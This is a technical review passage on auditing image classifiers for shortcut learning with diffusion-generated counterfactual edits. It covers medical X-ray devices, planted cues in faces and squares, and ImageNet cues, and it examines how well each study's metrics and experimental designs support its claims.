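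Signed averages can hide reliance on a cue that raises the disease score in some patients and lowers it in others. It helps to compare absolute changes with those of a matched reference model, which has the same architecture and a similar amount of training data, but with the shortcut balanced. Both classifiers receive the same edited images, including any artefacts. An absolute change of 0.36 compared with 0.12 for the reference is good evidence of reliance, whereas 0.15 compared with 0.12 is weak evidence.

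To build such a reference, the auditor needs enough patients with only the disease and enough with only the device, and has to be able to repeat the training. This may be impossible for a purchased classifier. Both measures also depend on how confident the classifier is. If its probabilities all lie between 0.4 and 0.6, they can't change by more than 0.2, even if it relies only on the pacemaker. A reference model with a very different spread of probabilities would therefore be a poor comparison.

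### Chest drains that stayed behind

The result for chest drains is more worrying than the overall trend. Removing the drain lowered the fully biased classifier's predicted probability by only 0.04, even though the classifier's AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.65 when drains no longer matched the diagnosis. An auditor who tested only removals would have cleared a classifier that relied heavily on drains.

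Adding a drain raised the probability by 0.22. The balanced test set contains equal numbers of diseased patients with and without drains, so fully switching the drains should exchange the two groups, and removal should have about the same effect as addition. The most likely reason removal had a smaller effect is that the edits left much of each drain in place. FastDiME's drain removals shifted even the guiding classifier's probability by only 0.22 on average, compared with 0.76 for pacemakers. The added drains may also have been unusually easy to see, which would exaggerate the effect of additions.

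Labeling errors may have contributed. The NIH collection had no drain labels for patients without the disease, so Weng and colleagues trained a network on 3,543 annotated images to label the rest, and favored the images it was most confident about. Its mistakes could have put some of these patients' images in the wrong group in the training sets and the balanced test set, so some "removals" may have started from an image without a drain.

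Real classifiers behave differently on images with drains. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a network trained on the NIH collection that had an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. This gap is a good reason to suspect that the network uses the drain as a shortcut, but an edit that leaves the drain visible can't show whether it does.

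Removing pacemakers and smiles had a larger effect than adding them, but the reverse was true for drains and rulers. At 75% bias, removing rulers changed the average probability by 0.01, while adding them changed it by 0.09. An auditor should therefore test both additions and removals, and use a classifier that didn't guide the edits to check how often each type succeeded.

In *MedDiME* (September 2026), Zeng, Guo and colleagues report stronger edits from rerunning FastDiME on 512 × 512 pixel images with a different guiding classifier. Pacemaker removals shifted the guiding classifier's probability by 0.96, and ruler edits by 0.84, up from 0.37 in the original paper. A more confident guiding classifier could account for some of the increase. Their own method edits compressed latents and is about four times as fast as FastDiME. It needs a guiding classifier that works on latents. That would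 be a drawback for explaining an existing image classifier, but it is fine here because the guiding classifier isn't the one under audit.

Zeng and colleagues didn't run the shortcut test, and they tested only the removal of pacemakers because diffusion models still struggle to draw such an intricate device. FastDiME's image-quality scores have the same restriction, but its shortcut test, contrary to Zeng and colleagues' description, also includes added pacemakers. Unrealistic devices may therefore have influenced the −0.26 result.

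### The guiding classifier and the disease

The test works only for a shortcut that somebody already suspects and has labelled in enough images to train a guiding classifier. Weng and colleagues argue that a good guiding classifier is easier to train than a good diagnostic one, because shortcuts are usually easier to recognise than the disease, which is what makes them shortcuts. The next section covers tests in which nobody has to name the shortcut.

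The generator may also change the disease when it edits the device. The reverse happened in *PRISM*, where text-guided edits that removed heart enlargement also removed the pacemaker. If removing a pacemaker also shrinks the heart, even a classifier that uses only the heart will give a lower probability of heart enlargement, and the test will wrongly indicate a shortcut.

As a precaution, Weng and colleagues train the guiding classifier for the medical images only on patients with the disease. If all the hearts in its training set are enlarged, an enlarged heart doesn't help predict a pacemaker, so the gradient is less likely to alter the heart. They also confine the changes with FastDiME's automatic mask.

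Neither precaution is complete. Patients with pacemakers may have more severe disease than other patients with enlarged hearts, so heart size could still help predict whether a patient has a pacemaker. The guiding classifier also has to guide edits to images of patients without the disease, who were not in its training data. Restricting which patients it is trained on also doesn't change the diffusion model's own associations between devices and diseases.

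The balanced classifier provides a partial check on whether removing pacemakers also shrank the heart. If it regularly did, the classifier's predicted probability should have fallen, but the average change was only −0.01. However, this classifier has an AUROC of only 0.73, so it isn't very sensitive to heart size. The edits also lowered the balanced ruler classifier's AUROC from 0.85 to 0.81, so they may have damaged some signs of malignancy.

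But Weng and colleagues attribute most failed edits to guidance stopping while the shortcut is still visible. The edited images differ from those the guiding classifier was trained on, so a small change may be enough to flip its prediction and end the guidance. They suggest using an adversarially robust guiding classifier, which would require a more visible change before its prediction flipped. When the aim is to explain a particular classifier, adding a robust one makes the result harder to interpret, as in DVCE. This would not be a problem in the shortcut test, where the guiding classifier only has to produce a good edit.

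Failed edits reduce the measured effect. If fully removing a pacemaker lowers the classifier's predicted probability by 0.40, but only 73% of the edits succeed and the rest change nothing, the average drop is 0.29. Excluding the failed edits would correct this, but the remaining images might be the ones with small or simple devices.

FastDiME was designed for compact features, and its mask gets in the way when a shortcut affects the whole image. Weng and colleagues suggest extra loss terms or looser settings for such cases but didn't test them on the medical images.

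### The X-ray view as a shortcut

*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, September 2026) repeated the design with a shortcut that affects the whole image, the view from which the X-ray is taken. Radiographers can take a chest X-ray with the beam passing from back to front, usually with the patient standing, or from front to back, which is common for patients too ill to stand. The view changes the apparent size of the heart and the position of the shoulder blades, so editing inside a mask around one object can't switch it.

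The generator, RadCF, uses latent flow matching, which learns the direction to move a compressed image along a straight path between data and noise. It takes as inputs the view, the patient's sex and age, and whether there is fluid around the lungs. It switches the view by inversion, without a guiding classifier.

Xing and colleagues planted ten levels of correlation between fluid around the lungs and the view, and trained classifiers at each level. Switching the view changed 11% of the predictions at the lowest level and 47% at the highest. The AUROC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so nobody could have identified the view as the problem from those scores.

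Their lowest level, described as having no bias, isn't quite balanced. Fluid is present in 17.9% of the back-to-front images and 9.9% of the others, so some of the 11% may reflect a real shortcut. At the highest level, the shares are 81.0% and 0.6%. Like the absolute change, the change rate ignores direction, and it counts only predictions that cross the threshold of 0.5.

As a control, the researchers flipped, shifted and recoloured the original images slightly. The change rate for these images stayed flat as the bias increased, so the biased classifiers weren't simply more sensitive to any disturbance. The control is a useful addition to Weng and colleagues' design, but it contains no generated pixels. A RadCF reconstruction that kept the original view would have been a closer match.

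RadCF's edits may also have changed the disease. In a separate evaluation, a classifier still assigned the original fluid status to 72.6% of images after an edit to the view, compared with 82.7% after an edit to age. Some of the mismatches are the classifier's own errors, but the lower figure for view suggests that changing the view disturbs the signs of fluid. Devices were even harder to edit, and on BRAX, another collection of chest X-rays, an independent classifier confirmed only 72.9% of the edits that added or removed one.

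Such confirmation rates depend on the classifier used. When Xing and colleagues ran the same edits of lung fluid through six public classifiers, the share judged successful ranged from 32.0% to 47.2%, although the ranking of the editing methods hardly changed. Correcting an audit for failed edits would therefore give a different result with each classifier.

The team also used view-switched images as extra training data. At the strongest bias, the change rate was 59.3% without these images and 11.5% with them. One version of RadCF made the training images and another made the test images, because a classifier might otherwise learn to ignore one generator's peculiarities and only appear to have lost the shortcut. This precaution is sensible, but the two versions may share some peculiarities. The untreated rate had a standard deviation of 19.7 percentage points across the five training runs,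 so a single classifier per level of bias provides little basis for a precise estimate.

### One disease as a shortcut for another

In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) used on-off edits to test four existing chest X-ray models in which no shortcut had been planted. They suspected that a model trained to detect many diseases at once might use one disease as evidence for another. Their editor adds a finding, such as "right upper lobe mass", to a normal X-ray by partly noising the image and then denoising it under a text prompt. They compared the models' predictions for all other findings before and after the edit.

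All four models raised their predictions for findings that were not part of the requested edit. For Ark+, a large general-purpose model, adding a lung mass raised predictions for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the models treat signs of illness in general as evidence for each particular disease.

A radiologist and a radiology resident had checked 800 of the edited images and found 93% of them realistic. For the six findings kept for the main test, the requested finding was present in 89 to 99% of cases. But they also saw an enlarged heart in 35 to 50% of the images whose prompt named a different finding, and in 92% of those meant to show fluid in the lungs. A perfect detector of enlarged hearts would correctly raise its average probability by 0.35 to 0.50 on the first group, so the rise in predicted heart enlargement is poor evidence of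 a shortcut. The evidence is better for findings that the two readers rarely saw unless the prompt named them.

Cooke and colleagues acknowledge this problem and warn that the edits may contain changes that no reader can see but that affect the models. They also didn't show the readers any real X-rays for comparison, so it is unclear how many real ones the readers would have judged realistic. A stricter version of the test would use only edits in which the readers saw the requested finding and nothing else. It would also report the result for each pair of findings separately.

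## Whether class-flipping edits reveal a planted shortcut

In the pacemaker test, the auditor already suspected pacemakers. In a harder test, a researcher plants a shortcut in the training data, so they know what the classifier has learned, and then uses an editing method to flip the class without giving it any information about the shortcut. The edits may not change the shortcut, and even if they do, a person who doesn't know about it may not notice.

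### Smiles and gender

Early tests of this kind used smiling and gender. Researchers chose training faces so that every man smiled and no woman did, trained a classifier to detect smiles, and edited faces until its prediction flipped. An editing method passed if the person's apparent gender changed along with the smile.

When gender and smiling overlap completely in the training data, the result is hard to interpret because the data don't determine which feature the classifier uses. If it uses only gender, a faithful edit turns a man into a woman and leaves the mouth unchanged, which fails a test that expects both to change. A generator trained on the same faces may change both because they always vary together in its training data. Testing the classifier on smiling women and serious men would show which feature it relies on.

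Jeanneret and colleagues object that the test is too extreme. It assumes that only two attributes are correlated, and perfectly so, whereas in CelebA many attributes correlate with smiling to different degrees. A low count of changed attributes can therefore mean a method missed some correlated cues.

Their alternative, the correlation difference, uses a separate network $O_a$ that predicts whether attribute $a$ is present. If $M_q(x)$ is image $x$ after an edit that targets attribute $q$, the change in attribute $a$ is

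$$\delta_a(x)=O_a\big(M_q(x)\big)-O_a(x),$$

which is 1 if the attribute appears, −1 if it disappears and 0 otherwise. The score compares two correlations for each attribute:

$$\text{CD}=\sum_a\big|c_{qa}-c^M_{qa}\big|.$$

Here $c_{qa}$ is the correlation between the labels for $q$ and $a$, and $c^M_{qa}$ is the correlation between the changes $\delta_q$ and $\delta_a$ over all successful edits. Lower scores are better. DiME scored 2.30 and the autoencoder method DiVE, with 100 optimisation steps, scored 2.36, a difference of 0.0015 per attribute over 40 attributes. DiME had looked clearly better when measured by the number of attributes changed (3.72 versus 4.63), but Jeanneret and colleagues conclude that this count exaggerated its lead.

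The correlation difference is also flawed because its target $c_{qa}$ comes from the labels and is the same for every classifier, regardless of what the classifier has learned. Suppose the labels for heavy make-up and smiling have a correlation of 0.3. If a classifier ignores make-up, faithful edits leave it alone, apart from stray changes. The correlation between changes in make-up and changes in smiling is about 0, so make-up adds 0.3 to the score. If another classifier relies on make-up, faithful edits might add it with half of the new smiles and remove it with half of the lost ones. With equally many edits in each direction, the correlation is the square root of that share, or 0.71, so make-up adds 0.41.

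Both sets of edits are faithful, but both are penalised. A perfect score for this attribute requires changing make-up in 9% of the images, since the square root of 0.09 is 0.3. A method could achieve this without using the classifier if its generator has learned how often smiles and make-up occur together. Ordinary classifiers tend to pick up correlations from their training data, but an audit is supposed to find out whether a particular one has.

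### Would an uninformed person notice?

The best evidence on whether people notice unknown shortcuts comes from other kinds of explanation. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted three signals (a hospital tag, vertical stripes and a blurred background) in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. Each signal marked a single class. To confirm that a classifier had learned the signal, they added it to images that the classifier had assigned to other classes. They counted the classifier as reliant on the signal if more than 85% of these images moved to the marked class, and as normal if fewer than 10% did so for every signal and class.

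The tests covered three methods: heat maps, a measure of the influence of named concepts, and a search for the most influential training images. On hand X-rays that contained the tag, heat maps from the classifier that relied on it had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map of the tag, where 1 means identical. But heat maps from the normal classifier, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

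An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may only look at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues compared the reliant classifier's heat maps on such images with the normal one's and concluded that the maps give no sign of the shortcut. Their numbers support this less clearly, because the maps did differ. For three of the four heat-map methods, the similarity was between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak by their own rule of thumb. However, two separately trained networks may produce different maps anyway, and the engineer usually has only one network to look at.

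The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Only some were told about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median rating, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Explanation shown | Normal classifier, not warned | Reliant classifier, not warned | Normal classifier, warned | Reliant classifier, warned |
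|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influence of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

People rejected the classifier that relied on the shortcut only when they had been both warned and shown the influence of named concepts. Without a warning, explanations lowered its rating from 4 to 3, which suggests some doubt but not rejection. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) presents a more optimistic view of such explanations, with a subtitle stating that some "may be effective" for unknown shortcuts.

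Adebayo and colleagues didn't test counterfactual edits, which may avoid one of the limitations they found. A heat map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image, but an edit towards the marked class can draw one if the generator is able to produce tags and the guidance leads it to do so. A blurred background would still be hard to identify as the cue, because diffusion edits often smooth an image slightly and a viewer could mistake the blur for a side effect. Researchers could repeat the experiment by showing edits to people who don't know about the signal, and include edits for a normal classifier as a control.

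### Follicle size and the question put to the judge

Class-flipping edits can suggest which shortcut a classifier uses when heat maps don't, as in a case from toxicology. Laboratories test whether a chemical harms fertility by counting primordial and growing follicles, the structures in the ovary that hold egg cells. Growing follicles have more layers of cells around the egg, but they also tend to be larger, so a classifier can use size as a shortcut. Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, found that heat maps of an accurate follicle detector didn't highlight the cell layers, but also didn't show what the detector used instead. They then trained a classifier on the same follicles and made class-flipping edits, which changed the follicles' size.

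These edits came from a normalizing flow, an invertible type of generator that predates diffusion models, so the result supports class-flipping edits in general rather than diffusion. The researchers went on to use such edits to correct the classifier. Their method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, repeats these steps:

1. Edit training images until the classifier predicts another class.
2. Have a judge decide whether each edit changed the feature that defines the class, such as the cell layers.
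3. If it didn't, add the edited image to the training data with its original label. An enlarged primordial follicle thus stays "primordial".
4. Retrain the classifier.

The 2023 version also adds the approved edits, with their new label. If the edits show the shortcut, retraining should make the classifier rely on it less.

The judge can be a person, who needs to know what defines the class but not what the shortcut is. "Did the cell layers change?" is an easier question than "What changed?" This makes the method practical for correcting a classifier, but a successful correction doesn't show that the judge would have discovered the shortcut. In the follicle experiment, the judges were the researchers, who already suspected that size was the shortcut.

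In another experiment, Bender and colleagues planted a copyright tag, a brightness shift or a colour shift in CelebA faces to mark blond hair. When the cue was most strongly correlated with hair colour, accuracy on balanced images fell to as low as 50%, which is chance. Retraining brought it closer to the 91% of a classifier trained on balanced data. The edits made the tag cue easy to spot. The brightness shift was at most 24 of 255 grey levels in either direction, and they admit that it wasn't obvious what the edit had changed, even though they had planted the cue.

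### How often the planted cue changes

*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, a 2025 paper from the same group, tests diffusion edits on planted shortcuts. It argues that researchers have focused on image quality and on keeping changes small, and it proposes three other criteria. An edit should reflect what the classifier responds to (fidelity), change only a few features, all of which a person can name (understandability), and come with alternative edits that reveal other cues (sufficiency).

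To measure fidelity, the researchers train a copy of the classifier, starting from different random weights, to imitate the original's outputs. They then count how many of the edits that flip the original also flip the copy. An adversarial pattern that depends on the original's exact weights should not flip the copy. The copy should also inherit the original's shortcuts, which makes it more suitable for an audit than an independently trained classifier. But if two cues almost always occur together in the images used for copying, the copy can imitate the original by relying on one cue when the original relies on the other.

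The paper's own method, SCE, also gets its gradients from a copy of the classifier trained to respond more smoothly. After each step, SCE restores the parts of the image that changed little. To find a second cue, it makes another edit that cannot repeat the first one's changes.

The table covers three planted shortcuts, all with a ResNet-18 classifier. The last column gives the share of the classifier's errors on unbiased data that retraining removed.

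| Shortcut | Method | Flip rate | Flips shared by the copy | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright tag for smiling | ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 37.8% |
| | DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 3.0% |
| | FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 8.3% |
| | SCE | 94.0% | 100.0% | 69.6% |
| Background for the brightness of a square | ACE | 3.4% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| | DiME | 31.9% | 28.4% | 9.3% |
| | FastDiME | 24.0% | 36.7% | −3.3% |
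| | SCE | 100.0% | 96.1% | 93.4% |
| Hospital for cancerous tissue | ACE | 56.5% | 29.2% | 7.0% |
| | DiME | 93.0% | 44.6% | −3.8% |
| | FastDiME | 77.5% | 60.0% | 16.3% |
| | SCE | 53.0% | 100.0% | 22.0% |

With the copyright tag, DiME flipped 88.5% of predictions, but only about one flip in eight carried over to the copy. DiME's edits had worked well on ordinary smile classifiers, so success there is weak evidence of how a method handles a shortcut. SCE leads in the share of flips that carry over partly because it gets its gradients from one copy and the test uses another.

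The background experiment is the most direct test of whether edits reveal the shortcut. Each image shows a small square on a plain background. The label depends on the square's brightness, but the classifier has learned to use the background's brightness instead. The researchers divided the rate at which successful edits changed the background by the rate expected from the classifier's reliance on it. This ratio was 104% for SCE, 37% for ACE, 7% for FastDiME and 0% for DiME. SCE exceeded 100% because its edits changed the background slightly more often than expected. These figures exclude failed edits. When those are included, ACE, DiME and FastDiME each revealed the shortcut in fewer than 2% of attempts.

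*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) attributes the weak results of the older methods partly to a bias toward features that cover few pixels. The background covers most of the image, so an auditor using any of those methods with its usual settings could see only small local changes and conclude that the background doesn't matter.

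### Accuracy after retraining

In the same 2025 paper, Bender and colleagues used SCE to generate the edits for counterfactual knowledge distillation. They averaged accuracy over four groups (each of the two classes, with and without the shortcut). A classifier that relies entirely on the shortcut gets two groups right and two wrong, so it averages 50%.

The four datasets with a controlled correlation each had 1,000 training images and a correlation of 0.96 between label and shortcut. If both features are evenly split, they agree in 98% of images. The follicle dataset had 1,507 images and kept its natural correlation, with size alone enough to classify 82% of the images correctly. The last column gives the best result among five other correction methods.

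| Label | Shortcut | Before | After | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Background brightness | 51.1% | 94.5% | 78.6% |
| Smiling | Copyright tag | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% |
| Blond hair | Gender | 72.7% | 79.1% | 77.5% |
| Cancerous tissue | Hospital | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% |
| Growing follicle | Follicle size | 65.9% | 83.9% | 79.8% |

Bender and colleagues say the comparison disadvantaged their method because its rivals received perfect labels for the shortcut. But in most experiments their judge was an oracle, a second classifier trained on a larger dataset without the planted correlation. They kept an edited image for retraining only when the oracle's prediction differed from the audited classifier's. An auditor who had such an oracle could use it in place of the faulty classifier, as the 2023 paper also points out. The oracle is useful for experiments,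 but it produces better results than a hospital or laboratory could expect.

Bender and colleagues also compared judges on the square images, using a weaker correlation of 0.6. The oracle helped most, but a person also helped, as did an automatic judge that checked whether an edit had changed mainly the square or mainly the background. A judge that decided at random reduced accuracy to chance, which they take as evidence that the benefit comes from the judge's knowledge and not from the extra images. However, random decisions add wrong labels, so this control shows mainly that wrong labels lower accuracy.

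Ordinary diffusion augmentation, which adds varied images without using the classifier or a judge, is a fairer control. It raised accuracy to 54.9% for the squares and 63.1% for smiling, and had no effect on the other three datasets. Extra generated images alone therefore don't explain most of the improvement.

### Judging directions instead of images

Judging thousands of edits takes a lot of work. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) reduces it by having the judge assess each type of change once. The method, DiDAE, encodes an image with a large pretrained network such as CLIP, splits the code into separate directions, shifts the code along one of them, and decodes the result with a diffusion model. Ideally, one direction corresponds to the background and another to the square. A person can look at examples for each direction and decide whether it changes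 the class. If the dataset has labels for the features, a program can decide instead.

To flip a particular classifier, DiDAE first approximates it with a linear function of the code $z$, with weights $w$. It then shifts the code along direction $v_k$ just far enough to reverse the sign of the score:

$$z'=z-\frac{2\,w^\top z}{w^\top v_k}\,v_k.$$

For example, let $z=(1,1)$ and $w=(0.9,0.1)$, so that the score is 1. Changing the score to −1 takes a shift of about −2.2 along the first direction and −20 along the second, which the classifier hardly uses. The formula reverses the score along every direction with a non-zero weight, so a flip along the background direction doesn't show that the classifier relies much on the background. The size of the shift is more informative. A very large shift may also take the code outside the range the decoder can handle, so the decoded image may not flip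 the real classifier's prediction.

Bender and Morik planted shortcuts that agreed with the label in 98% of training images and tested on 1,000 balanced images per dataset. Retraining a ResNet-18 with DiDAE's edits raised its average group accuracy from 51.1% to 91.9% for the squares, and from 74.3% to 78.3% for blond hair with gender as the shortcut. On the same two tasks, linear classifiers that use the pretrained network's codes improved from 73.4% to 92.4% and from 55.0% to 72.3%. Deleting the shortcut's direction from the codes improved them less, to 87.6% and 66.8%.

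DiDAE makes about 64 edits per second on square images and 12 on faces, compared with about 3 and 1 for FastDiME. But the judge assesses whole directions, so a mistake affects many images. If the "background" direction also changes the square, some of the new training images will have the wrong label.

### Better accuracy with unfaithful edits

Retraining can work well even if most of the edits are poor. On the square images, only 17.5% of DiDAE's edits flipped both the classifier and its copy, yet retraining removed up to 83% of the errors. Without the component that keeps changes sparse, SCE's edits changed the background at only 26% of the expected rate, but retraining still removed 69% of the errors.

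This is possible because the judge filters the edits and a minority of useful ones is enough. Suppose that 980 of 1,000 training images follow the shortcut and 20 contradict it. The method edits all 1,000, and only 200 edits swap the background while leaving the square alone. If the judge discards the other 800, the retraining set has 1,200 images, and 220 of them contradict the shortcut, which is 18% instead of 2%. Relying on the background now causes more training errors, so retraining can discourage the classifier from using it even though most of the edits didn't reveal the shortcut.

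Useful edits needn't be faithful either. If the generator accidentally changes the background while an adversarial pattern flips the prediction, the judge will see an unchanged square and keep the original label. Training on that image still teaches the classifier to ignore the background, even though the adversarial pattern caused the flip.

The improvement may also be unrelated to the planted shortcut. In the 2025 experiments, counterfactual knowledge distillation improved accuracy even when the planted correlation was zero. Bender and colleagues suggest that it corrected other, unknown shortcuts, but the classifier may also have benefited from the oracle's general knowledge of the task.

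Results for the same editing method also vary widely. When FastDiME supplied the edits for the square images, accuracy rose from 51.1% to 88.1% in the 2025 retraining paper, a 76% reduction in errors. The reduction was −3.3% in the criteria paper and 8.8% in the DiDAE paper. The DiDAE paper used the same type of classifier, an equally strong correlation and the same retraining settings as the 2025 paper, so the difference between them is hard to explain. A single retraining result is therefore weak evidence about the quality of an editing method.

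When the shortcut is planted, researchers can check each edit more directly by pasting the original pixels back. Suppose an edit changed both the square and the background. If the original prediction returns only when they restore the background, the edit flipped the prediction through the shortcut. If neither restoration alone brings the prediction back, either change may have been enough to flip it, or the flip may have come from a pattern nobody can see.

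## What the edits have shown about ordinary classifiers

A classifier trained in the usual way on real photographs has no deliberately planted shortcut that researchers can check its edits against, so a cue that appears in those edits is only a hypothesis until somebody tests it. DVCE, LDCE and ACE each proposed a few such cues, and some of the papers also tested theirs on new photographs.

### Five ImageNet classes

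Augustin and colleagues used DVCE to look for misleading cues in three ImageNet classifiers: an adversarially robust ResNet-50 and two ordinary networks, the Swin Transformer and ConvNeXt. They edited photographs towards five classes and searched the training photographs for explanations.

| Target class | What the edits added | What the training photographs show |
|---|---|---|
| Tench, a freshwater fish | Human hands and faces | Anglers holding up their catch |
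| White shark | Bars of a cage | Cages that protect divers |
| Granny smith | Lettering, with the robust network only | No explanation offered |
| Bee | Flowers, but no bee | Flowers, often much larger than the bee |
| Tiger cat, a striped house cat | A tiger's face | Tigers with the wrong label |

SVCE, the earlier method that optimises pixels directly, had already found the hands, bars and lettering in the same robust ResNet-50. SVCE has no diffusion model, so the hands in a tench edit can't come only from a generator trained on many pictures of anglers, and the robust classifier itself must respond to them.

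The evidence is weaker for the two ordinary networks, because their edits showed the known cues only in some photographs and the robust helper may have supplied them. The flowers and the tiger's face appeared with all three classifiers, though more clearly with some than with others, and the helper may have supplied these too.

The tiger cat problem differs from the others because it comes from mislabeled training data. ImageNet has a separate class for tigers, but some of its "tiger cat" training photographs show tigers. A classifier that gives a tiger's face a high "tiger cat" score has therefore learned its labels correctly. The edit exposed the error, and the remedy is to correct the labels.

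The lettering on green apples remains unexplained. The two networks without it had first trained on a much larger version of ImageNet before their final training on the usual one. Augustin and colleagues suggest that this may have weakened the cue, but say that only a more detailed analysis could settle the question. The two networks also differ from the robust one in architecture and in their lack of adversarial training, so any of these differences could be responsible. Comparing two copies of one architecture, one trained with the extra data and one without, would isolate its effect.

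For all five classes, the evidence is a few example photographs. Augustin and colleagues didn't count how often each cue appeared, repeat these edits with different random noise, or test the cues on unedited photographs.

### From a picture of flowers to a claim about bees

An edit that adds flowers and raises the "bee" score has several possible explanations. The classifier may respond to flowers. The diffusion model or the robust helper may have drawn them while an invisible pattern raised the score. Or the flowers may matter in that one photograph and nowhere else. Four steps lead from the picture to a claim about the classifier:

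1. **The flowers recur.** The auditor edits many photographs towards "bee", with several random seeds for each, and counts the edits that gain flowers. Edits towards another insect serve as a comparison, because a generator may put flowers around any insect.
2. **Adding flowers alone raises the score.** The auditor adds flowers without using the classifier's gradient and checks that no bee has appeared with them.
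3. **Removing flowers from real bee photographs lowers the score.** The bee itself has to stay as it was.
4. **The training data explain the cue.** Flowers should be more common in "bee" photographs than in those of most other classes.

DVCE's bee finding covers part of the first step, with examples from three classifiers, and part of the fourth, with sample training photographs from the class. It doesn't cover the second or third step. Augustin and colleagues say that flowers raise the confidence in "bee", but their evidence for this is the guided edit itself.

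The second step doesn't require a generator. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) looked for real photographs that show a suspected cue without the object. It found the cues by splitting a robust ResNet-50's score for each class into components that vary across the training photographs. A person looked at the ten most promising components for each class, which took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person checked the results, 322 suspicious components in 233 classes remained.

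One of these cues was the bird feeder, for the class "hummingbird". Four ImageNet classifiers labelled web photographs of feeders without a hummingbird as "hummingbird", even when bees were sitting on the feeder. Neuhaus and colleagues call a cue harmful if it can trigger the class without the object. They accept some uses of context, since people also use context to become more certain of what they see.

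The feeder matters for the bee claim because parts of it imitate flowers, and bees and hummingbirds both appear with flowers. Adding flowers to a photograph could therefore raise both scores. For example, raw scores of 2 for "bee", 2 for "hummingbird" and 4 for everything else combined give "bee" a probability of 11%. If flowers add 1 to the first score and 3 to the second, the probability of "bee" falls to 9% even though its raw score has risen. An auditor should therefore record the raw scores as well as the probabilities.

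It also shows why the fourth step has to include other classes. A feeder is visible in 15% of the hummingbird training photographs and partly visible in another 15%. Feeders appear with no other class in the training set, so a classifier can treat one as near-certain evidence of a hummingbird, even though most hummingbird photographs don't have one. Flowers are common in bee photographs but also appear with other classes, so they are weaker evidence of a bee.

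### Three errors of a ResNet-50

Farid and colleagues used LDCE to edit photographs that an ordinary ResNet-50 had misclassified, changing them towards the correct class. Each change suggests what was missing or misleading in the original. For example, a young bald eagle gained the white head that these birds develop only as adults. Other edits suggested that the network mistakes painted wooden spoons for maracas and closed-toe sandals for running shoes.

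The network seems to require a white head, which some bald eagles lack. This isn't a shortcut like a pacemaker, because a white head is a true feature of adult bald eagles. LDCE may exaggerate this requirement, because its filter favours changes that match what the diffusion model associates with "a photo of a bald eagle", which probably includes a white head.

To test the three findings, Farid and colleagues first tried to make new images with InstructPix2Pix, an editor that takes written instructions. It often failed to follow them, and the researchers take this as a sign that the errors are not limited to this ResNet-50. That could be true if the editor has also learned to draw every bald eagle with a white head, but an editor can fail for many other reasons.

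They then collected 50 real photographs from the internet for each type of error. ResNet-50 misclassified 44 of the young eagles (88%), 37 of the painted spoons (74%) and 24 of the closed-toe sandals (48%), enough to show that the network has trouble with each group.

However, the photographs don't isolate the effect of the white head, because young bald eagles also lack the white tail and differ from adults in plumage and beak. Farid and colleagues give no error rate for photographs of adult eagles collected in the same way, so part of the 88% error rate could come from the difference between web photographs and ImageNet. Painting only the head white in the 50 photographs, or darkening it in photographs of adults, would directly test the effect of head color.

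Finally, they retrained the network's last layer on ImageNet plus half of the new photographs and tested it on the other half. The error rates fell by 40 per cent for eagles, 32 per cent for spoons and 16 per cent for sandals. These are probably percentage points, since all three are multiples of 4 and one photograph in 25 is 4 per cent. That would mean 10, 8 and 4 fewer errors. This is a practical benefit of the audit, but it doesn't confirm the explanation, because extra photographs of young eagles should help the network recognise them whatever it had been missing before.

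The LDCE study comes closest to the third of the four steps, but it uses real photographs that lack the feature instead of removing the feature. For the first step, Farid and colleagues recommend running each edit with several seeds, but they don't say how often the white head recurred.

### A frown in front of the camera

Jeanneret and colleagues examined ACE's edits for two face classifiers trained on CelebA-HQ, one for age and one for smiling. Many of the edits from "young" to "old" added a frown. To test whether a real frown would have the same effect, they photographed one person without and then with a frown, against the same background. The prediction changed from "young" to "old".

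This test carries out the second step with a real photograph instead of a generated edit, so neither diffusion artefacts nor a helper's biases can explain the flip. But a frown moves the brows, the eyes and the skin around them together, and the camera or the head may also have moved slightly. Several photographs with each expression would show how much the score varies when the expression stays the same.

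One person is also a very small sample. Even if the researchers had picked that person at random, a single success would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a frown flipping the classification for as few as 5% of people. The classification would flip easily for someone whose score was already close to the boundary.

The edits suggested that high cheekbones and red cheeks make the classifier more likely to predict smiling. Jeanneret and colleagues report that it labelled a person with high cheekbones as smiling when they were not, and that red make-up on the cheeks raised its confidence further. They don't say how many people they tested. The make-up test is the better experiment because the same face can be tested with and without make-up, whereas testing cheekbones means comparing different people, who also differ in other ways.

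The cheekbone result is still plausible. A smile lifts the cheeks, so raised cheeks correlate with the label in almost any collection of faces, and the classifier could mislabel a face with relaxed cheeks. Jeanneret and colleagues didn't check the training photographs for this pattern or for frowns among older people, so the fourth step remains incomplete for both classifiers.

### Generated images that divide two classifiers

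DiG-IN, which Augustin presented at the CVPR conference in 2024, can start without a photograph. It looks for an image that one classifier assigns to a class and another doesn't. If $p_f$ and $p_g$ are the two classifiers' probabilities for class $y$, it solves

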